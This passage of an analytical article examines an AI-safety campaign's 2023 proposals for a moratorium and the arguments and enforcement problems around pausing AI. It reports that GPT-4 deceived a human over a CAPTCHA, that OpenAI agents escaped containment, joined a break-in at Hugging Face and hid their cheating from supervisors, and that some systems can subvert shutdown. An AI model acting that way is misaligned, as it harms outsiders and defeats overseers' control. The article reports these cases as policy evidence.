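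European Union law now uses the same number for a milder purpose. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model that generates text, images or video normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. Its provider must then document the model, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also test it for dangers, reduce them, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Neither threshold prohibits anything. The Commission can also place a model below 10²⁵ FLOP in the stricter class. The campaign's ministerial power would have dealt with better algorithms in much the same way, except that the Act lists criteria for the decision.

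| Model or rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the campaign's limit |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign's limit on government use | 10²³ | 1 |
| EU guideline for a general-purpose model | 10²³ | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 3.15 × 10²³ | about 3 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 100 |
| GPT-4 (Epoch AI's estimate) | about 2 × 10²⁵ | about 200 |

In addition to a compute test, the Campaign for AI Safety wanted agencies to avoid AI that showed signs of any of nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-attack, deception, persuasion, long-term planning and copying itself. It took the list from a research paper on testing models for extreme risks. GPT-4 would have failed this test on the campaign's own evidence. The campaign's submission said testers had found that the model could pretend to be a blind person to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

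Robodebt, the best-known example of government harm in the submission, fits neither test. It was a Commonwealth scheme that automatically, and often wrongly, demanded money back from welfare recipients. It averaged people's annual incomes, which takes almost no computing power and involves no deception by a machine. Robodebt is a strong argument for human checks on automated decisions, which the campaign also requested, but it doesn't support a limit on training compute.

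### Liability, disclosure and licences

If a business chose between job applicants using AI software that was biased against a minority, the Campaign for AI Safety wanted a rejected applicant to be able to sue the business, the software's supplier and the laboratory that trained the underlying model. It compared this to the strict rules that already applied to manufacturers of ordinary products.

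Under the detailed proposal by two of Shine's lawyers, the law would presume that an AI developer owed a duty both to its users and to outsiders who had no contract with it, and the developer could try to rebut the presumption in court. The duty would apply only to significant harm, but this would include purely mental harm, such as stress or embarrassment, and purely financial loss. Any terms of use that excluded liability or stopped people joining a class action would be void. Both lawyers worked in Shine's class actions practice, which would have benefited from more such cases, though the European Commission was proposing something similar at the time. The Commission withdrew its AI liability proposal in 2025, but a separate EU directive on defective products, adopted in 2024, covers software.

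Rules of this kind suit harms after which someone can still sue and the company can pay. They are weaker against catastrophe, because a developer cannot lose more than it owns, however many people its product kills. The campaign could reasonably want these rules for lesser harms and still think they cannot replace a ban.

The Campaign for AI Safety based its disclosure proposal on an outline AI safety bill that Senator Scott Wiener had introduced in California in September 2023. New South Wales had no leading AI laboratory to inspect, but Google, Meta and Microsoft did business there, so the campaign proposed regulating sales. A company supplying highly advanced general AI in the state would have to disclose the system's performance, training data, intended uses and safety test results. State law already required businesses to tell customers certain things before a sale, so this proposal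 needed the least new regulatory machinery of those the campaign made. The campaign exempted customer support chatbots as low-risk, though they can run on the kind of general model it wanted to cover.

The campaign proposed that if Britain or the United States began to license AI developers, New South Wales should admit high-risk systems only from developers with such a licence. This would have spared the state the cost of its own inspectorate, but the protection would have depended on foreign legislatures. The campaign cited an American plan from Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, which never became law.

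### Moving money to safety research

The Campaign for AI Safety thought that businesses were adopting AI quickly enough without subsidies. It asked the state to move its industry funding to safety research, and to free up grants earmarked for AI capability research, "computer science or fundamental science" for the same purpose. Including fundamental science goes much further than the rest of the request, since it could take money from fields such as astronomy. The campaign did not specify an amount. If the state did help businesses, the campaign wanted the money to go to local companies, preferably small ones in risky fields, such as health clinics, and not to be spent on credits for AI tools.

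A commenter on Samoylov's founding post had warned that existing work could be relabelled as safety research, but the submission included no safeguard against this. Deciding which work counted would have been especially hard in New South Wales, where, according to the campaign, the field was only beginning.

### Copyright as a brake

The Campaign for AI Safety's July paper, *Inquiry into artificial intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2023), made nine recommendations about copyright. AI companies would need specific consent from the owner of each work they used for training, given in a separate agreement rather than by ticking a box on a website. Owners could allow training but refuse to let a model imitate their style, and could bargain collectively for payment. Developers would have to publish references to all the works they had used. Training on text generated by another model would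 count as training on that model's own training data. Both the developer and the user of a model would be liable for infringement, "fair use" would not excuse training, and nobody could claim copyright in material that came substantially from AI.

The campaign gave three reasons why this mattered for safety. The first concerned "emergent abilities", which appear in large models but not in smaller ones and are therefore hard to foresee. If researchers could see the training data, they could better judge whether a model had acquired a new skill or was repeating text from that data. This is a good argument for disclosure, though not for consent or payment. The campaign also misread one of its sources. It cited a paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues for the idea that the size of the training data might explain emergent abilities, but their main argument is that these abilities often appear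 because of how researchers score the tests.

Second, the campaign contrasted AI companies' claims about benefiting humanity with their failure to pay artists. It had polled American adults and found that 66% thought artists should be paid when companies trained AI on their work. The campaign thought this contrast should make people suspicious of the companies' motives, and that enforcing copyright would reduce the companies' power.

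The third reason was delay. If companies had to license their data, they would need time to regroup, and this "can help cool down competitive race dynamics". Copyright would then act as a substitute for a moratorium, one that musicians and publishers could support without any opinion on AGI. It would have been unreliable, because a company with enough money could buy licences and carry on, and Australian copyright law has little effect on training in other countries. Copyright was also a Commonwealth matter, as the campaign acknowledged, so it could only ask New South Wales to press other parliaments to act. In October 2025 the Commonwealth ruled out a new exception that would have let AI companies train on copyrighted works without permission.

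### Responses that are harder to trace

The campaign also reportedly responded to inquiries by South Australia, the Canadian government and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). No copies have come to light, so it is uncertain what the responses said, or even whether the campaign sent all three. The CMA opened its review of AI models in May 2023 and published a first report in September, according to its *AI Foundation Models* (2023). The campaign knew the CMA's work, and in New South Wales it cited an earlier CMA paper to support its fear that a few AI suppliers could dominate many markets at once.

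The campaign had also planned to respond to a consultation in the United States and to the British government's March 2023 white paper on AI. There is no confirmation that it sent either response.

### What governments did next

The New South Wales committee held its first hearing on 8 March 2024. Its second was on 11 March, according to the NSW Parliament's transcript, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in New South Wales* (2024). At the first hearing, a member asked Stefan Hajkowicz of CSIRO, the national science agency, whether the state should look to places such as the EU when it wrote its rules. He said it should look at the EU's law "with a lot of interest". The campaign had given similar advice, but anyone who followed AI regulation that year might have done the same.

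The committee reported in July 2024. Its recommendations included a review of gaps in existing law and a chief AI officer for the state government, neither of which would stop anyone from developing AI. It is unconfirmed whether the committee heard from the campaign or cited either submission. The campaign had also wanted gaps in the law filled, but that is a standard request, so the overlap is no evidence that the committee got the idea from the campaign.

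National policy moved towards binding rules and then away from them. The Commonwealth's 2023 discussion paper considered whether Australia should prohibit high-risk applications or technologies, although the model it proposed was based on managing risk, according to King & Wood Mallesons' *Have your say on the regulation of artificial intelligence in Australia* (2023). In September 2024 Ed Husic, the minister who had received Samoylov's petition, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI and introduced a voluntary safety standard. *Mandatory Guardrails*, a summary by the Australian charity Good Ancestors, called his paper much more mature than the 2023 paper and noted that it acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. "Australians want stronger protections on AI, we've heard that, we've listened," Husic said, as quoted in PYMNTS's *Australia and US Propose Oversight as Industry Urges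 California AI Bill Signing*.

Australia entered 2026 without the mandatory guardrails its minister had proposed and without a legal limit on how powerful an AI system anyone could build. In December 2025 the government released a National AI Plan that put economic growth, infrastructure and the adoption of AI ahead of comprehensive new legislation, according to a February 2026 update to *Australian Government Publishes Interim Response on AI* (Werner, 2024). The plan included an AI Safety Institute, which was still recruiting staff when the research centre ADM+S published *Australia's official plan for AI safety*. The centre contrasted Australia with South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, which had all passed AI laws.

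## The argument for stopping and the objections to it

Samoylov made his case for a moratorium in pieces, across a forum post, some comments, a press statement and the campaign's advice to governments. No interview or essay in which he set out the whole of it has come to light. Put together, the pieces make this argument:

1. People can misuse more capable AI or lose control of it.
2. Developers cannot explain how their models work or reliably control them.
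3. Competition gives developers little reason to wait until they can.
4. The AI that already exists can provide benefits for many more years.
5. So governments should stop developers from making AI more capable.

Samoylov himself stated the danger in Roy Morgan's press release, where he spoke of AI "that can be misused or cause grave accidents". He stated the conclusion in the comments on his founding post, where he wrote that stopping such AI would take the force of law. He also doubted that anyone would solve alignment soon, which is close to the premise about control. The rest of the argument comes from the Campaign for AI Safety's New South Wales submission, which names no author. In it, the campaign wrote that developers did not understand the inner workings of their models, that they had "little private incentive" to put safety first during a race, and that existing AI still had great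 benefits to offer.

The conclusion does not follow from those premises alone. A government could accept all four and still let companies build a dangerous model, then restrict who may use it. The campaign answered that people can copy a powerful system once it exists, so governments should act before anyone builds it. The argument also assumes that governments can enforce a stop and that researchers would use the time well. Samoylov wanted "unfathomable amounts of resources" for alignment research, with laws and treaties to keep the situation under control until, he hoped, people worked out what to do. If the research made no progress, governments would have to keep the stop in place forever or lift it with the danger undiminished.

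### The "optimal level" of 2023

The campaign told the New South Wales inquiry in October 2023 that AI was then "at an optimal level where the benefits are maximised and risks are manageable". This is the most unusual part of its case, and the argument for a moratorium doesn't depend on it, since an advocate can accept that better AI would do more good and object only to the danger.

Taken literally, the claim means that no AI more capable than GPT-4 could bring any further benefit. More charitably, the campaign may have meant benefits minus expected harm, in which case the best level of capability is the point at which a further gain would add as much expected harm as benefit. The campaign needed some estimate of both to show that AI had reached this point, and it offered neither. It would also be quite a coincidence if companies had reached the best possible level that year.

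The campaign's own evidence also fits poorly with its description of the risks as "manageable". It described an MIT experiment in which students without scientific training spent an hour with existing chatbots and got guidance on four potential pandemic pathogens. The campaign also wanted to keep government agencies from using GPT-4-class models at all. It may have meant that the risks would be manageable under its proposed rules.

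Later gains show that AI's benefits were nowhere near their maximum. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. AI has also become much better at paid work. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects that AI agents, programs that pursue a task on their own, complete to a professional standard. The best agent managed 2.5% in October 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A moratorium at GPT-4's level would have prevented both advances. But freelancers who do such work may not consider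 the second a benefit, and neither advance settles whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks.

Failures of control have grown along with the gains. In July 2026, more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, and many of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions. This is strong evidence for the premise that developers cannot reliably control their models, because OpenAI had good reason to contain its own safety exercise and failed. The break-in is weaker evidence that people could lose control of AI permanently, since the agents were trying to succeed in a test and attacked one company.

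A government can accept this evidence and still reject the conclusion. In a 2026 speech, Charlton, an Australian minister, said AI systems were already cheating and deceiving in ways their creators never intended. He proposed more testing by an Australian AI Safety Institute, which was already operating. He also disputed the campaign's view of competition, arguing that no country would win the AI race with technology its own citizens did not trust. The need for public trust gives companies a reason to avoid visible failures, but a weaker reason to look for hidden dangers when doing so would lose them their lead.

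### Whether a pause would backfire

Critics have argued against moratoriums in general, but there is no known published critique of Samoylov's own case for one. Commenters on his founding post criticised his outreach plans and said little about the moratorium. One wanted an organisation that would campaign only for a moratorium.

*AI pause will likely backfire*, by the AI researcher Nora Belrose, made the most detailed case against a pause. Belrose argued that alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on real systems and correcting what goes wrong. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, the leading model at the time, which Belrose thought people could already align fairly well. The field had faced a similar limit before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to study and, according to Belrose, produced theory that was mostly useless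 or misleading.

A pause could also make later progress more sudden. Suppose a government stops companies from training larger models but lets chipmakers carry on. Belrose assumed that the computing power a given sum buys would keep doubling every 2.5 years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. The same money would then buy 16 times as much computing after a ten-year pause (four doublings) and 256 times as much after twenty years (eight doublings). If the government lifted the pause all at once, developers could use all of it immediately. Critics call this unused capacity a "hardware overhang". The AI that followed need not be more powerful than it would have been without a pause, but it would arrive in one jump. In *Pause For Thought*, his Astral Codex Ten summary of the debate, Scott Alexander explained that gradual progress lets people find and fix faults in relatively simple systems before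 they face powerful ones.

Belrose also worried that if only some countries paused, the least cautious researchers would work for laboratories elsewhere, perhaps remotely, and governments outside the pause would try to overtake those inside it. Companies would exploit the definition of a banned model, for example by getting more out of fewer parameters. That would have been a weakness in the campaign's treaty brief, which set its limit in parameters. The proposed ban in New South Wales was less likely to drive developers away, because the state had almost none.

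The obvious reply to the overhang is to restrict hardware too. Belrose pointed out that most pause proposals of the time did not, because chips have so many other uses. Some later proposals do, including the "Compute Pause Button" designed by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), which would restrict access to the computing power needed for dangerous training runs and cap chip production. In the United States, Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed safeguards. That would slow the build-up of computing power in one country, but designers could keep improving the chips that data centres use.

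The Hugging Face break-in is evidence both for and against Belrose's views on alignment research. Belrose had argued that training adjusts every part of a model's internal workings, so it would almost surely make a secret plan to harm people less likely. The agents' concealment of their conduct from supervisors counts against that optimism, though cheating on a test is very different from murder. Belrose had also argued that researchers learn from real systems, and they could hardly have studied more than a thousand agents conspiring if they had been limited to GPT-4. But the break-in is also evidence that learning this way can endanger outsiders.

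### Enforcement between rivals

Belrose also doubted that rival states would ever agree to stop, because each would gain economically and militarily by refusing to sign or by cheating. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published in 2026, makes the same objection by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Inspectors can find a uranium enrichment plant, but AI depends on data, algorithms, computing power and talent spread around the world, so a country that slows down can't be sure its rivals have too.

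The best technical reply focuses on chips. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements and divided enforcement into three jobs: supervising known facilities, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They think governments could manage the first two. Inspectors can cut the power to a known facility as a last resort, and new chips are easier to track because very few companies can make advanced ones. The Dutch firm ASML builds all the machines that print these chips' finest features, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors.

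Finding chips that people have already hidden is much harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. It had identified the buildings for only 15% of the total, although it had looked only for large sites. A summary of the research, *Is a pause enforceable?*, puts the threshold for reliable detection at roughly the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Deliberate concealment could raise that threshold.

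A rough calculation shows what this would have meant for the campaign's demands. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in training. Ten thousand of them would then perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They could reach Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2 × 10²⁵, in about 58 days. A site that inspectors could easily miss could therefore have trained a model at the very limit the campaign proposed in New South Wales. The limit in the treaty brief was hopeless to police this way. By a common rule of thumb, a developer trains a model with 500 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens:

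6 × (5 × 10⁸) × 10¹⁰ = 3 × 10¹⁹

A single H100 could do that in less than a day.

Better algorithms make detection harder still, because developers need fewer chips for the same result. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that a lasting halt would have to cover algorithms and data as well as computing power. But governments would then have to monitor researchers' work as well as their purchases. That strengthens another of Belrose's fears, that a worldwide system strong enough to enforce a pause could lead to permanent tyranny.

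The campaign wants to keep using existing AI, which also makes a moratorium harder to enforce. A commenter on *Is a pause enforceable?* pointed out that if data centres may run established models but not develop new ones, inspectors can no longer treat all activity as suspicious.

None of this shows whether a government's rivals would sign. Koopmanschap and Barten assessed only technical feasibility and left out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes. *AI breakout time*, a 2026 proposal, sets a more modest aim, modelled on the old nuclear deal that was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. Under similar controls on AI, inspectors could miss some cheating as long as other countries still had time to respond before the cheater reached the prohibited level of AI.

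### The cost of waiting

Even a perfectly enforced moratorium would have drawbacks. Matthew Barnett, who took part in the same debate as Belrose, objected that a pause would delay AI's medical and economic benefits. He thought an indefinite pause would be much worse than a brief one, and probably harmful overall. Some moratoriums end quickly, as biologists' voluntary halt on recombinant DNA research did in the 1970s, while others become lasting bans. Samoylov had asked for an indefinite stop, so he could not reply that the delay would be short.

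His campaign replied that existing AI had plenty left to offer. That makes waiting less harmful, but a patient whom only a better model could help would still have to wait. A stronger reply compares the deaths caused by delay with the risk of extinction. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose more advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, so that a year's delay leads to 6 million deaths. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 6 million ÷ 8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points.

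That is a small reduction, and someone who takes extinction seriously may think a year of good safety research could easily achieve it. The length of the pause also matters, because the 6 million deaths recur every year while the risk can fall only to zero. If research stopped making progress after five years, every further year would add deaths without reducing the risk, unless lifting the pause would bring the danger straight back. And if Belrose was right that a pause makes catastrophe more likely, there is no reduction in risk to weigh against the deaths. The objection about lost benefits therefore depends heavily on the one about backfiring.

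### How much detail a demand needs

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people. Critics including Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the White House on AI, objected that the statement did not explain how to carry out the ban. Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus can motivate people to work out the details. The Center for AI Safety summarised the exchange.

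Samoylov's campaign did try to supply details, and its difficulties support both sides. The treaty brief and the New South Wales submission included thresholds, penalties and monitoring, which a short statement cannot cover. But the thresholds contradicted one another, and a critic could find the mistakes just by comparing the thresholds with existing models. A small group can avoid such errors by asking for a principle and leaving the numbers to specialists, but it then does not know whether workable numbers exist.

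Specialists have since done much of that work. In a talk called *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict research. He discussed sanctioning violators and even destroying their infrastructure, and acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell benign work from dangerous work. Ball's complaint still applies to the 2025 statement, but no longer to the whole field.

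### The demands of 2025 and 2026

More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the superintelligence statement by the time the Center for AI Safety reported on it. In September 2026, Sanders and Casar followed with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Data for Progress asked voters about. The bill's terms in the table below come from *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

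| | Campaign for AI Safety, 2023 | Statement, October 2025 | US bill, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What would stop | Models above 500 million parameters (treaty brief) or more powerful than GPT-4 (New South Wales) | Superintelligence | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development |
| Until when | Universal agreement that resuming is safe and ethical (treaty brief); no end date (New South Wales) | Broad scientific consensus on safety, and strong public support | Never for superintelligence; for the pause, until a federal regulator has set safety rules |
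| Where | Worldwide (treaty brief) or one state | No place specified | United States, which would also seek international agreements |

Like the campaign's call, the statement is open-ended and sets a condition instead of a date. But "broad" consensus is easier to reach than universal agreement, and a signatory could support models far more capable than GPT-4 as long as they fell short of superintelligence.

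*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, is closer to Samoylov's demand than its title suggests, because it defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Most people would call that AGI, the technology Samoylov wanted to stop. The bill would also outlaw systems with dangerous abilities such as subverting shutdown commands, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*. The campaign had likewise wanted a national ban that took dangerous capabilities into account. But the bill's general pause would end once a regulator had its rules and review process in place, which could happen without a breakthrough in alignment. Samoylov expected no such breakthrough soon and wanted capabilities research to stay shut down.

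Sanders also relied on the premise about control. According to Common Dreams, he said the leaders of the major AI companies had publicly acknowledged that they did not fully understand the technology and that it was escaping their control. His announcement cited the Hugging Face break-in. The bill has not become law.
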